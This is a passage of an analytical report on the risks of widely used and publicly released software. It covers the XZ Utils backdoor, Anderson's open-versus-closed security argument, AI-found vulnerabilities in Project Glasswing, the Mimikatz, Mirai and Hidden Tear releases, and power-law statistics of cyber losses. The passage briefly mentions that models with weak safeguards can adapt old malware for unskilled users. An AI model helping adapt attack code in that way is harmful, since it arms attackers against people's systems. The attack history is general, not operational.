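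A count of attacks also leaves out the work thousands of organisations did to prevent them. The emergency delayed fixes for other vulnerabilities, and the Board worried that exhausted security staff would leave the profession.

### The XZ Utils backdoor

XZ Utils is a set of open-source tools for compressing files, and nearly every Linux system includes it. For years one unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, did most of the work. In 2022 several strangers complained on the project's mailing list that he was too slow and said he should let someone else take over. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that XZ was an unpaid hobby. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had been sending in useful patches since 2021, and Collin gradually let Jia Tan share the work. By 2023 Jia Tan could publish new versions.

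In February 2024 Jia Tan published a version of XZ with a backdoor, a hidden way into the systems that installed it. Parts of the backdoor were in files that looked like test samples for the compression tools. A script needed to assemble them was in the packaged download but not in the public source repository, where a reviewer would normally look. On some Linux systems, the program that administrators use to log in remotely loads code from XZ. On those systems, the backdoor would have let anyone with a certain secret key run commands without logging in.

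Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, was running speed tests on a pre-release version of Debian Linux when he noticed that remote logins were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than usual. He remembered strange error messages from earlier tests, traced both problems to XZ, and published his findings on 29 March 2024. The backdoor had been in public releases for about five weeks. It had reached pre-release versions of Debian and Fedora, but not the stable versions that most servers run.

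Schueller and Wachs model what happens when a maintainer leaves. The XZ case is worse, because an attacker replaced an overworked maintainer and used the trust that came with the job. Log4j's volunteers made an honest mistake in a component that happened to be widely used, but whoever was behind Jia Tan presumably chose XZ because so many systems relied on it.

Freund was partly lucky, since he might not have noticed a slightly faster backdoor. Once he was suspicious, he could also read the source and take the program apart, which is harder with a commercial product. But Jia Tan relied on openness too, since open-source maintainers commonly accept help from people they have never met.

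### What near misses can show

A single near miss such as Log4Shell is limited evidence that security experts exaggerate, though some people draw that conclusion from it. Someone might be unsure whether a flaw this severe leads to catastrophe half the time or one time in a hundred. A harmless outcome would have a 50 percent chance under the first view and a 99 percent chance under the second, so seeing one should shift that person's odds towards the second view by a factor of about two.

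When a flaw like Log4Shell passes without catastrophe, that is some evidence that such flaws are rarely catastrophic, but not much. If five of them passed this way, the view that about half lead to catastrophe would be hard to defend, because the chance of that record would be only 3 percent. If one in ten led to catastrophe, the chance would be 59 percent, so the record would still fit that rate fairly well. At that rate, with one such flaw every two years, a catastrophe would happen about every twenty years. A few very large events make up much of the recorded cost of cyber incidents, so several quiet years can make the risk look smaller than it is.

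The calculation also assumes that observers can recognise a harmless outcome. With Log4Shell they couldn't be sure, because a spy who got in through log4j in December 2021 would have had good reason to stay hidden. The outcome may also have been good partly because thousands of people worked through the holidays to patch their systems. If they work less urgently next time because nothing seemed to happen last time, past outcomes will no longer be a good guide to future ones.

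The XZ case showed that a patient attacker can take over a component used across the internet. How often this happens is much harder to estimate, because people know only about the backdoors that somebody caught. The number still undiscovered would be about a ninth of the number found if defenders catch nine in ten, but about nine times the number found if they catch one in ten. Freund's discovery depended on several coincidences, which suggests that the catch rate is not very high. There was probably at least one other attempt. In April 2024 the OpenJS Foundation, which hosts many JavaScript projects, said that strangers had sent it vague warnings about urgent vulnerabilities and asked to be made maintainers of a popular project, which it refused.

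### Is openness to blame?

Proprietary software has caused similar losses. In May 2023 a criminal group called Cl0p began exploiting a previously unknown flaw in MOVEit, a commercial file-transfer program, and stole data from more than 2,000 organisations. Many of the people affected had never heard of MOVEit, which their payroll or pension contractors used. In 2020 hackers hid a backdoor in updates to SolarWinds' network-management software. Their method resembled the one in the XZ case, but this backdoor reached thousands of customers.

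On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that, by Microsoft's estimate, crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed operations, although the fault affected fewer than 1 percent of Windows machines and involved no attacker. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines couldn't start up properly to receive the correction, so people had to repair them one by one.

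Developers who give up control over other people's copies of their software can neither help nor harm those users as quickly. The CrowdStrike outage happened so fast because the company could update its customers' machines automatically. Log4j's maintainers couldn't do that, so the flaw was slow to fix, but they also could not have crashed millions of computers in an hour.

These cases suggest that a single fault does so much damage more because the code is widely used than because it is open. They are weak evidence on whether open or closed code fails more often, because people remember them for their size and nobody has a matching list of the faults that did little damage. Openness did make some of the trouble worse. Log4j's maintainers fixed the flaw in public, where attackers could watch, and they had no list of customers to warn. Openness also leads to wider use, because programmers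 can add a free component to a product without asking their employer to buy anything, which is a large part of why Log4j was in so many places.

### Anderson's symmetry argument

In the 2002 paper *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, Cambridge University computer scientist Ross Anderson asked whether publishing source code helps attackers more than defenders. Some people argued that more readers would find and fix more flaws, while others argued that attackers could read the code too. Anderson showed that under certain ideal assumptions the two effects cancel exactly.

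His starting point is a result about testing large programs. Testers find the obvious flaws first, and each further flaw takes longer. If they remove every flaw they find, then after t hours of testing the rate at which new failures appear is roughly

E ≈ K / t

where K depends on the quality of the original code. With K equal to 1, a program that has had 10,000 hours of testing fails about once in every further 10,000 hours.

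Suppose that hiding the source makes every flaw λ times harder to find. If testers can read the source but attackers can't, the attackers' rate of discovery drops to K/(λt), and secrecy helps. But if testers also work without the source, their t hours of testing find only as many flaws as t/λ hours with it. Someone with the source would then find the remaining flaws at a rate of K/(t/λ), or λK/t. Attackers without the source are λ times slower, so they find flaws at a rate of K/t, the same as if the program were open.

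Suppose λ is 5. Then 10,000 hours of testing without the source do as much good as 2,000 hours with it. After that testing, someone with the source would need about 2,000 hours to find the next flaw, and an attacker without it would need five times as long, or about 10,000 hours. The closed program is harder to search, but testing has left more flaws in it.

Companies' own testers can read the source. Anderson replied that a few dozen employees test a large commercial product for perhaps a year, after which tens of thousands of outsiders test it without the source. The outsiders' combined effort soon outweighs the employees', even if λ is as high as 100.

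The symmetry holds in the long run but not on the day of release. When a developer publishes the source of a previously closed program, attackers immediately start finding flaws λ times faster, whether or not the earlier testers had the source. The risk falls again only as new testers remove flaws. A developer who plans to open up an old, widely used program therefore has good reason to pay for a thorough security review first.

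Anderson wrote in a 2005 chapter, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*, that the argument was meant to help people concentrate on the differences that matter, after some readers took it to mean that open and closed programs are equally secure in practice. The result holds only if a program has enough flaws for statistics to work, the flaws are independent and alike, and people find them at random and fix each one immediately. The formula also leaves out how many users each flaw affects. Even if the symmetry were perfect, a flaw in a component with a million users would put all of them at risk at once.

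### How the symmetry breaks

People rarely fix a flaw as soon as they find it. Anderson noted that by 2005 most attacks on networks used flaws that were already public and had a patch. In 2017 hackers stole the personal data of more than 100 million people from the credit agency Equifax through a flaw in Apache Struts, an open-source component. Its maintainers had already released a patch. Delay can be reasonable, because a patch can break a system that a company needs every day. But publishing a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. In 2022 attackers worked out how to exploit flaws in VMware products within 48 hours of the company releasing updates.

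Anderson mentions an argument by the security researcher Eric Rescorla that it might be better to leave some flaws unfixed. If a program has a great many unrelated flaws, fixing one makes it hardly any safer, but announcing the fix makes every unpatched copy easy to attack. The argument is weaker when attackers are likely to find the flaw themselves, and it fails when they are already using it, as they were with log4j by the time Apache released its fix.

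Whether maintainers are volunteers or employees also matters. Anderson thought that volunteers might write better code, because they know others will read it, and might take bug reports more seriously than employees who see them as extra work. His team once gave a vendor a grace period before publishing a flaw, and the vendor spent all of it arguing about which department was to blame. But employees are easier to organise and have working hours for fixing flaws. Log4j's volunteers had no employer to provide a security expert when they needed one in 2013.

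Attackers and defenders also direct their effort differently. Volunteers tend to fix the faults that annoy them, so few check the code that runs smartcard readers, while a hostile government can assign a team to it. Attackers also have the advantage of needing only one flaw. Anderson imagines a program with a million flaws, each of which takes a billion hours to find on average. An attacker can expect to find one of them in about 1,000 hours. A defender who works for a million hours will find about a thousand, and the chance that these include the attacker's flaw is about 1 in 1,000. The same calculation applies to open and closed programs.

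Finally, flaws are often related, so finding one can lead people to others. Banks protected cash machine PINs with special processors whose obscure design drew almost no outside attention for many years. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found more, and the technology became largely ineffective. Secrecy had protected the processors, but it had also kept away people who might have found the flaws early, when fewer machines depended on the processors.

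### When AI finds flaws faster than people fix them

In 2026 AI models made it much easier to find flaws in software. In Anderson's ideal world this would help attackers and defenders equally. In April the AI company Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source groups access to its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source projects itself and publishes running totals, which allow a rough test of the assumption that people fix flaws as soon as they find them.

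The totals from Anthropic (2026) for 2 November were as follows:

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by its models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had thus released patches for about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives a much lower count by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. Garrity found 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 marked as reported in Anthropic's public ledger, which lists each flaw the company has reported or plans to report. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the 217 are only those with the status "fixed", while the 629 include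 every flaw for which Anthropic knows maintainers have released a patch, so the higher figure is the better estimate of repairs. VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities and Anthropic sells the model, so each has a commercial interest in how people read the numbers. On either count, most of the reported flaws had no known patch.

The gap between reported and patched flaws has grown. In May, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quoted Anthropic's totals as 1,596 flaws reported and 97 patched. By November, the share patched had doubled from 6 to 12 percent, but the number of unpatched flaws had risen from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Some of the newer reports were only weeks old, and patches take time to write. Once maintainers release a patch, users still have to install it.

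Not every report is correct. Outside firms confirmed 94.2 percent of the findings they reviewed, but they had reviewed only about a sixth of the total. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports straight to maintainers without that check, in some cases because maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. In October it introduced a scanner that lets maintainers request a search of their own project and sort the results themselves. Reviewers are in short supply, and the scanner shifts more of the work to maintainers, many of whom are volunteers.

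Anthropic sent 45 vulnerability reports to Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a data-transfer tool used by a vast number of devices. According to Poireault, he had assessed 34 of them by early November, of which 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor ones. These results may be worse than average, because people have searched curl for flaws for decades and probably few easy ones are left. But someone still had to read the 19 mistaken reports to find out that they were wrong. Since late October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, which Cornelißen attributes to the "avalanche" of reports from all sources.

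Companies with paid engineers seem to be coping better. Anthropic wrote in May that a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. This fits the idea that a shortage of paid time is slowing open-source projects, but outsiders can't see how many flaws these companies have found and not yet fixed, so they may be coping less well than they appear to be.

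So far attackers have made little visible use of these flaws. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) lists 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, and attackers are known to have exploited only two. That is mildly reassuring, but most of the unpatched flaws are still secret, so the list omits them. They will do little harm if only Anthropic and the maintainers know about them.

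Others may well find them, however. Garrity's count also includes 1,654 duplicates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of the company's own findings, so the number is not evidence, as Garrity takes it to be, that other people are finding the flaws first. It may partly reflect one flaw causing several different crashes. It may also mean that repeated searches with similar models tend to turn up the same flaws, so an attacker with a similar model could find them too. If the best open-weight models are still 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones in cyber skills, as AISI estimated in July, maintainers have roughly that long to fix what a new closed model finds before anyone can download a model that can find it too. Anthropic reported its first 1,596 flaws by 22 May, so that time may already have run out for any that are still unpatched.

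## How a few users turn released tools to harm

A tool's total benefit depends mostly on its ordinary users, but the worst harm may come from a single unusual one. Imagine a free program that checks an office's computers for weak passwords. A million people download it, and it saves each of them $100 of work on average, for a total benefit of $100 million. One of them uses it to help shut down a chain of hospitals, at a cost of $1 billion. The release has then done ten times as much harm as good, even though the typical user is an administrator who used it to save a little work.

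Developers can't learn much about the rare dangerous user by studying typical users. If one user in a million is dangerous, a survey of 1,000 users has about a 0.1 percent chance of including a dangerous user, who would probably lie.

### One user in a million

Let p be the chance that any given user commits a serious misuse, and N the number of users. If the users act independently, the chance that none of them does so is (1 − p)^N, and the chance of at least one serious misuse is

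1 − (1 − p)^N

With p at one in a million and N at a million, this comes to about 63 percent. The result is very sensitive to p:

| Chance that a given user does serious harm | Expected number among a million users | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | Over 99.99% |

In this model, the expected harm and the benefit both grow in proportion to the number of users, so popularity alone does not make a tool harmful on balance. If each user gains $100 and p is one in a million, the release does more good than harm on average as long as a serious misuse costs less than $100 million, whether the tool has a thousand users or a billion. A larger audience mainly makes it more likely that a serious misuse will happen.

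### Why real users don't fit the formula

People choose which tools they use, so a tool's users aren't a random sample of humanity. Someone who wants to break into a bank goes looking for tools, and will find an obscure one that most people have never heard of. If ten people in the world would do serious harm with a program and all ten would find it anyway, the harm is about the same whether the program has ten thousand other users or ten million.

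Users also influence each other. Suppose there is a 1-in-10 chance that somebody writes an easy guide to misusing a tool. Each user's chance of doing serious harm is 1 in 100,000 with the guide and zero without it. Averaged over both cases, p is still one in a million, so the expected number of serious misuses among a million users is still one. But the chance of at least one falls from 63 percent to about 10 percent, because the misuses are now clustered, with about ten if the guide appears and none otherwise.

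The biggest difficulty is that p is small and poorly known. Serious harm usually requires intent, skill and means in the same person. If these were independent, and 1 user in 1,000 had the intent, 1 in 100 the skill and 1 in 10 the means, p would be one in a million. In practice they are related. A military hacking unit has all three, while many skilled programmers have good jobs and don't want to risk prison. A release can also change these shares, because an easy-to-use tool supplies some of the skill. If it raises the share of users with enough skill from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, p rises tenfold, and a misuse that was likely becomes almost certain.

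Past releases can't give a value for p either, because nobody knows how many people used the tools. They do show what sort of people used the tools to do harm, and how long the harm took to arrive.

### Mimikatz and NotPetya

The French programmer Benjamin Delpy created Mimikatz in 2007 to extract passwords from the memory of a Windows computer. An intruder must already control that computer to use the program, but the passwords may give access to other computers on the same network. According to the Center for Internet Security's *Mimikatz*, Delpy released the program to prove that Microsoft needed to change how Windows protected passwords. CIO's *What is Mimikatz* (2019) reports that Microsoft had dismissed his warning in 2011.

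Delpy foresaw that criminals would use his tool, Mimikatz. SecurityWeek's *The ‘Katz’ Out of the Bag* says he found a stranger at his laptop in a Moscow hotel room in 2011, and that another man demanded a copy after he gave a talk there the following year. Delpy handed it over and then published the code, so that defenders could understand the tool attackers were likely to use against them.

Intruders used Mimikatz even before its developer published the code. CISA's *Publicly Available Tools Seen in Cyber Incidents Worldwide*, a joint report by the cybersecurity authorities of five countries, describes its use in 2011 against DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates verifying the identity of websites. DigiNotar's customers lost trust in the company, and it filed for bankruptcy within a month.

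The worst case came six years later, on 27 June 2017, when malware known as NotPetya began encrypting computers in Ukraine and then around the world. It demanded a ransom, but US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team, found no evidence that the attackers could unlock files even after victims paid. US-CERT also found that NotPetya installed a modified version of Mimikatz. The US and British governments blamed the Russian military.

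The White House said the NotPetya attack had caused billions of dollars in damage and called it the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history (CNN, 2018). Boing Boing's *The true story of Notpetya* (2018), summarising an account by Andy Greenberg of Wired, puts the total at $10 billion. Some individual losses are better documented than the total. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) reports that the shipping company Maersk lost $300 million, and cites an estimate by the security company ESET that 80 percent of the damage was in Ukraine. In the US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment of Destructive Malware*, prosecutors put the losses of three other victims at nearly $1 billion. One of them, a hospital group in Pennsylvania, lost access to its most important systems, including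 those for surgery and radiology, for about a week.

Mimikatz was only one part of NotPetya, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole loss to Delpy's release. Nobody can say how much of the loss the release caused, because the malware's parts worked together.

### Mirai

A botnet is a network of machines that an attacker controls without their owners' knowledge. In 2016 Paras Jha, Josiah White and Dalton Norman, three Americans aged about 20, built one called Mirai from internet-connected cameras, routers and video recorders, many of which still had their factory passwords. They used it to flood websites with so much traffic that nobody else could reach them.

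Jha posted the source code on a forum on 30 September 2016. According to eWeek's *Mirai IoT Botnet Creators Plead Guilty for Roles in Cyber-Attacks*, the plea agreement says he wanted "plausible deniability", because if police found the code on his computer, it would no longer prove that he wrote it. He was not releasing it for teaching or research, and he almost certainly foresaw the harm, since he had used the code for attacks himself.

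On 21 October, three weeks after Mirai's code was made public, somebody used it against Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, and made Twitter and Netflix unreachable for many people. WHYY's *Former Rutgers student, Pa. man plead guilty to creating web-crashing 'botnet'* reports that prosecutors did not think Mirai's three authors were responsible for the attack, because the code was already public by then.

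In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, Antonakakis, April and colleagues traced the servers that controlled infected devices and found 33 groups with no shared infrastructure. They could not prove that each group had a different operator, but there were clearly several operators. The most damaging user was not especially inventive. The group that attacked Dyn was the largest by their measure, slightly ahead of the original botnet, but they saw no sign that its operators had developed the code any further. Another group kept adding new passwords and still ranked only 19th.

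That user may not have intended such a large disruption either, since the same group also attacked gaming services. Antonakakis and colleagues counted 15,194 attacks on 5,046 targets in the five months to February 2017. The targets included Minecraft servers, a Liberian phone company and a Russian cooking blog. Dozens of Mirai's own control servers were also targets, which suggests rival operators were fighting each other. Few of these victims would have published their losses, so any estimate of Mirai's total cost would be a guess.

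The copies outlived the original botnet. In 2018 the security company Avast described inexperienced hackers who made minor changes to the code, built new botnets and in some cases rented them out.

### Hidden Tear

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files and demands money for the key. In August 2015 the Turkish security researcher Utku Sen published a working example called Hidden Tear on GitHub for educational purposes. He knew criminals might use it. *Source Code for Cryptear Ransomware Released* (Weaver, 2016) reports that Sen weakened the encryption so that victims could recover their files without paying. Bonderud (2016) adds that the published version encrypted only files in a test folder. Sen also built a backdoor into a second project, EDA2, meant to let him retrieve victims' keys.

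Within five months criminals were using both projects. The makers of one version, Cryptear.B, handled the key so badly that researchers at the security company Trend Micro thought victims' files were beyond recovery, according to Security Affairs. SecurityWeek's *Encryption Flaw Used to Crack Cryptear Ransomware* reported that Sen then said he had broken its encryption, so his precaution seems to have worked in that case. It failed in others because criminals changed the code to leave out the backdoor, as WatchGuard's *Hidden Tear* notes. MalwareTech (2016) points out that even an intact backdoor led into the criminals' server, so Sen could not recover keys that were gone from it.

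The people behind another version, Magic, blackmailed Sen. According to Tripwire, they told him to delete his projects and pay three bitcoins, and in return offered to help their victims for free. He withdrew the code, and victims who asked got their files back. But by then the security company Kaspersky had counted more than two dozen spin-offs, according to SecurityWeek's *Variants Spawn From Hidden Tear Ransomware*, and other people had put copies online. An instalment of Trend Micro's *Ransomware Recap* dates the peak of Hidden Tear activity to October 2016, about nine months after Sen withdrew the code.

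Tripwire's claim that Hidden Tear caused a spike in ransomware incidents is hard to establish, because ransomware was already spreading fast when Sen published the code. The number of variants isn't enough to establish it either, since some may have infected thousands of people and others nobody. Sen's code surely did some harm, but no recorded losses from it resemble those from NotPetya.

### Would attackers have managed anyway?

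People who publish dangerous tools often argue, as some of the deepfake developers did, that attackers would have built or bought something similar anyway. If that is true, the release adds little risk, even if the attack is terrible. Large AI developers now test for this added, or marginal, risk before a release. The argument is much stronger in some of these cases than in others.

The argument that attackers could have built their own tools is strongest for NotPetya. The Justice Department accuses four of the Russian officers of writing parts of the malware, and people who could do that could almost certainly have written their own program to extract passwords, so their use of Mimikatz doesn't show that they needed it. CISA observes that even the most sophisticated groups use public tools, and that the wide availability of these tools makes it harder to identify who is behind an attack,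 which would appeal to a government that wants to deny involvement. Still, a tool that others have tested and improved for years saves even experts some work. Amateurs, whom CISA also lists among the users of such tools, gain far more from them.

The reply looks weak for Mirai, although alternatives did exist. *Mirai Beyond the Aftermath* (Joven, 2018) lists four earlier leaks of similar code going back to 2008, and people could already pay others to flood a website. But the code for Bashlite, Mirai's closest predecessor, had been available since 2014, and Antonakakis and colleagues describe Mirai as the first botnet of its kind to become a high-profile threat. Other people had Bashlite for about two years without causing anything like the Dyn attack, which came three weeks after they got Mirai. If Jha had kept the code to himself, his own group could have kept attacking people, but the police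 would have had one group to stop instead of many.

The amount of malware Joven counted for internet-connected devices rose from 13,281 in 2016 to 80,853 in 2018, but Mirai made up no more than about half of it in any of those years. This is a reason not to blame Mirai for everything that followed. Other criminals had also noticed that these devices were badly protected.

Hidden Tear falls somewhere in between. Security Affairs' *Hidden Tear Ransomware is now open Source and available on GitHub* mentions that criminals were already offering malware as a service when Sen published his code, so would-be extortionists could have bought it instead. Yet MalwareTech thought the people using Sen's code were not professional criminals, and the bungled key in Cryptear.B supports that. Trend Micro wrote that the code let even inexperienced developers extort money. Without it, some of them would probably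 have given up, but others might have paid for ransomware that lacked the weaknesses Sen had put in his, and their victims would have been worse off.

The reply is generally most convincing for the most capable attackers. That is somewhat reassuring if only a government could cause the worst outcome, but much less so for a tool like Mirai, which people of modest ability could use to take famous websites offline.

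### What defenders and teachers gained

The case that release helped is strongest for Mimikatz. Penetration testers, whom organisations hire to attack their own systems, use it to find weaknesses before criminals do. From Windows 8.1, released in 2013, Microsoft stopped keeping readable passwords in memory by default, and it later added stronger protection. Delpy, who wrote Mimikatz, had wanted roughly these changes and had tried a private warning before releasing the tool. The publicity after its release probably sped the changes up. They protect a very large number of computers, but nobody has counted the break-ins they prevented, so the benefit can't be compared with the damage from NotPetya.

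Mirai's code also helped researchers. Antonakakis and colleagues relied on it to design their measurements, and *Tracking Mirai variants* (2018) shows how defenders can tell families of the malware apart by extracting settings from samples. But researchers could also study Mirai without the published code. Before Jha posted it, the internet company Akamai had already worked out from samples how infected devices communicated with their controllers. Publication saved skilled defenders some time, but it gave unskilled attackers code they probably could not have written themselves.

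The case for Hidden Tear as a teaching tool is the weakest. MalwareTech argued that anyone who understands how a program encrypts a file already understands how ransomware works, so students didn't need a complete version with a control panel and a way to collect payment. That seems right, and Sen could have published only the encryption part with an explanation. He helped victims of Cryptear.B by breaking it, but that program was made from his own code.

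### Combinations with later inventions

Delpy could foresee that intruders would steal passwords with Mimikatz, but not what they would combine it with. NotPetya combined it with EternalBlue, an exploit that the US National Security Agency had developed and that leaked in 2017. Microsoft had already released a patch, but as Smarter MSP explains, the stolen passwords put even patched machines at risk. EternalBlue could get the malware into an unpatched computer, and an administrator's password found there could let it into patched ones.

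A developer can check a new tool only in combination with tools that already exist. If there are 1,000 of those, the new tool forms 1,000 pairs, which a patient team could check, and nearly 500,000 groups of three, which are too many for any team. If 200 more tools appear each year, then after five years the tool will form another 1,000 pairs that nobody could have considered before its release.

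Something similar happened to Mirai within two months of its code's release. In November 2016 one group added a way to break into home routers, causing an outage for customers of Deutsche Telekom, the German phone company.

Later inventions can also make an old tool less dangerous. New versions of Windows block or limit many of Mimikatz's features, although CISA warns that other people keep writing new modules for it. A tool that nobody maintains usually becomes less useful to attackers as the systems it targets improve.

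AI models may now slow that decline. In 2016, people who couldn't program had to use Mirai more or less as Jha had posted it. Now they can ask a model with weak safeguards to adapt the code to newer devices.

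## What the statistics of rare large losses show

No one can list every way a released tool might combine with later inventions, but researchers can measure the size and frequency of past losses from cyber incidents. These losses vary far more than most things people average. The tallest of 50,000 adults is less than a quarter taller than the average and adds almost nothing to their total height, but the costliest of 50,000 cyber incidents may account for a large part of the total loss.

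### Power laws

Statisticians often describe such losses with a power law. Under a power law, the chance that a loss exceeds an amount x is proportional to x raised to a negative power:

P(loss > x) ∝ x^(−b)

The number b is the tail exponent. A smaller b means a heavier tail, in which very large losses are more common. If b is 2, losses above $10 million are 100 times rarer than losses above $1 million. If b is 1, they are 10 times rarer, and if b is 0.5, they are only about 3 times rarer. The ratio is the same for larger losses, so if b is 1, losses above $10 billion are 10 times rarer than losses above $1 billion.

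Extreme values are more common among heavy-tailed losses than under an exponential distribution. Suppose one loss in ten exceeds $1 million. Under an exponential distribution, losses become ten times rarer with each additional $1 million, so only one in 10 billion exceeds $10 million. Under a power law with b equal to 1, one in 100 does. Someone who assumed the exponential distribution would plan as if losses above $10 million could never happen.

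Researchers usually fit a power law only to losses above some threshold. Smaller losses often follow a different pattern, and many go unreported.

### When the average has no limit

To find the expected loss under a power law, it helps to sort losses into tenfold bands, such as $1 million to $10 million and $10 million to $100 million. Losses in each band are ten times as large as those in the band below and 10^b times less likely, so each band contributes 10^(1−b) times as much to the expected loss as the one below.

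If b is 2, each band adds a tenth as much as the one below it, and the sum approaches about 1.11 times the first band's share. If b is 1, every band adds the same amount, so the sum keeps growing as bands are added. If b is less than 1, each band adds more than the one below it. The expected loss is therefore infinite if b is 1 or less, unless something caps the loss.

The same result follows from calculus. If u is the smallest loss the power law covers, losses between u and a ceiling c contribute

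b/(1 − b) × u^b × (c^(1−b) − u^(1−b))

to the expected loss, for any b other than 1. When b is below 1, this grows without limit as c rises.

Real losses are limited by how much there is to lose, so the true average is finite. But it depends heavily on that limit, and averages of past losses tend to keep rising as larger events occur. When b is below 1, the total loss over a period also grows faster than the period's length, roughly in proportion to the length raised to the power 1/b. With b at 0.7, doubling the period multiplies the total loss by about 2.7, even if the number of incidents per year stays the same.

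Insurers must charge at least what they expect to pay out. *Combination of traditional and parametric insurance* (2025) notes that full cover may be impossible if the expected loss is infinite. Insurers can keep their expected payout finite by limiting what they pay, and Eling, Ibragimov and Ning (2023), in *Time dynamics of cyber risk*, report that most cyber policies cover less than $1 million. The victims still bear any losses above the limit.

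### Measurements of stolen records

The earliest measurements counted stolen personal records, because few victims publish what an incident cost them. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, studied 956 incidents between 2000 and 2008, mostly in the United States. For incidents involving more than about 70,000 people's data, they found b to be 0.7 ± 0.1. The number of incidents rose steeply until 2006, but the proportion of large to small ones hardly changed. The distribution was much the same for companies, universities, government agencies and medical institutions.

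They also suggested an explanation. The largest thefts grew faster than organisation size, and among organisations of a given size, large thefts seemed about as likely as small ones. Once an intruder is inside, copying a million records apparently takes little more effort than copying a thousand.

In *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015) repeated the exercise with 619 large breaches from 2007 to 2015. They estimated that b had fallen from 0.57 to 0.37 over the period. They also found signs of a ceiling on breach size at about 200 million records, which they expected to rise by half within five years. A ceiling makes the average finite even when b is below 1. In one version of their model, with b at 0.47 and a ceiling of 152 million, the average large breach exposed 3.1 million records.

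That ceiling was much too low. Eling and colleagues mention that a 2013 breach at Yahoo involved nearly 3 billion accounts. It had already happened when Wheatley and colleagues made their estimate, but Yahoo had not yet disclosed it. Replacing 152 million with 3 billion in the same model, and leaving the other 619 breaches unchanged, raises the average large breach from 3.1 million records to about 15 million. One undisclosed breach therefore made the estimated average too low by a factor of nearly five.

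### Measurements of money

*The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (Shevchenko, Jang and colleagues, 2022) used a commercial database of 132,126 incidents from 2008 to 2020. Only 4,667, about 3.5 percent, had a known financial loss. Of these, 85 percent cost less than $2 million, 1.4 percent cost more than $100 million, and 0.17 percent, or about eight incidents, cost more than $1 billion. The costliest 0.5 percent accounted for about half of the total loss.

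They put the median loss at $108,000 and the mean at $16.8 million. The mean was well above the 90th percentile of $6.4 million, so at least 90% of losses were below the mean. A company that asked its neighbours what they had lost in a cyber incident would probably hear figures far below the mean.

Eling and colleagues estimated b in three databases. For the number of stolen records, b was well below 1, so the mean would be infinite if the number had no upper limit. For financial losses, b was higher, and several of the 95 percent confidence intervals included 1. It is therefore often unclear from the data whether the average financial loss is finite, partly because the estimates depend on a few dozen very large events.

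In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) studied events that hurt several organisations at once, which shared code can cause. They used Google's Gemini model to search insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 for losses with a common cause, and found more than 150 such events behind over 5,000 claims. They checked 600 of the model's labels by hand and found four mistakes. Claims don't show the full economic loss, so the researchers measured each event's size by its number of victims, adjusted for how many claims they had from each year.

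Their fit gave an exponent of 1.74 for the probability density, which describes how common events of exactly a given size are. The exponent for events above a given size is always one less, so b is 0.74. Events ten times larger are then 10^0.74, or about 5.5, times rarer. (One of their equations shows −1.74 where the calculation needs −0.74, but their result of 5.5 is right.)

The main evidence for a lighter tail comes from France. In *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz (2022) analysed 208,037 complaints to the Gendarmerie, the police force for rural areas and small towns. Of these, 60,985 included a financial loss. They estimated b at about 1.24, which implies a finite mean. Because data entry errors could easily distort the tail, they also checked the largest amounts by hand and corrected entries where a missing decimal point had turned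 €500.00 into €50,000.

| Study | What it measured | Tail exponent b |
|---|---|---|
| Maillart and Sornette | Records, 2000–2008 | 0.7 (0.6 to 0.8) |
| Wheatley and colleagues | Records, 2007–2015 | 0.57, falling to 0.37 |
| Eling and colleagues | Records, malicious breaches | 0.43 (0.38 to 0.48) |
| Eling and colleagues | Money, malicious incidents, Advisen database | 0.90 (0.63 to 1.17) |
| Eling and colleagues | Money, malicious incidents, SAS database | 0.97 (0.64 to 1.29) |
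| Eling and colleagues | Money, incidents due to negligence, SAS database | 1.15 (0.66 to 1.64) |
| Henderson and colleagues | Victims of multi-victim events | 0.74 |
| Dacorogna and colleagues | Money, police complaints | 1.24 (1.21 to 1.26) |

The French result conflicts with the others less than it seems to. Most of the complaints came from individuals, who can't lose more than they own or can borrow. An attack on a thousand people could also appear as a thousand separate complaints, which would hide the kind of event that Henderson and colleagues looked for. When Dacorogna and colleagues used a more traditional estimation method, they estimated b at about 1.04, with an interval from 0.73 to 1.8, so even these data don't rule out an infinite mean.

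### Where the expected loss comes from

Suppose financial losses follow a power law with b at 0.74, from a minimum of $1 million up to a ceiling of $1 billion. Each tenfold band then adds 10^0.26, or about 1.8, times as much expected loss as the band below it:

| Size of loss | Share of events | Share of expected loss |
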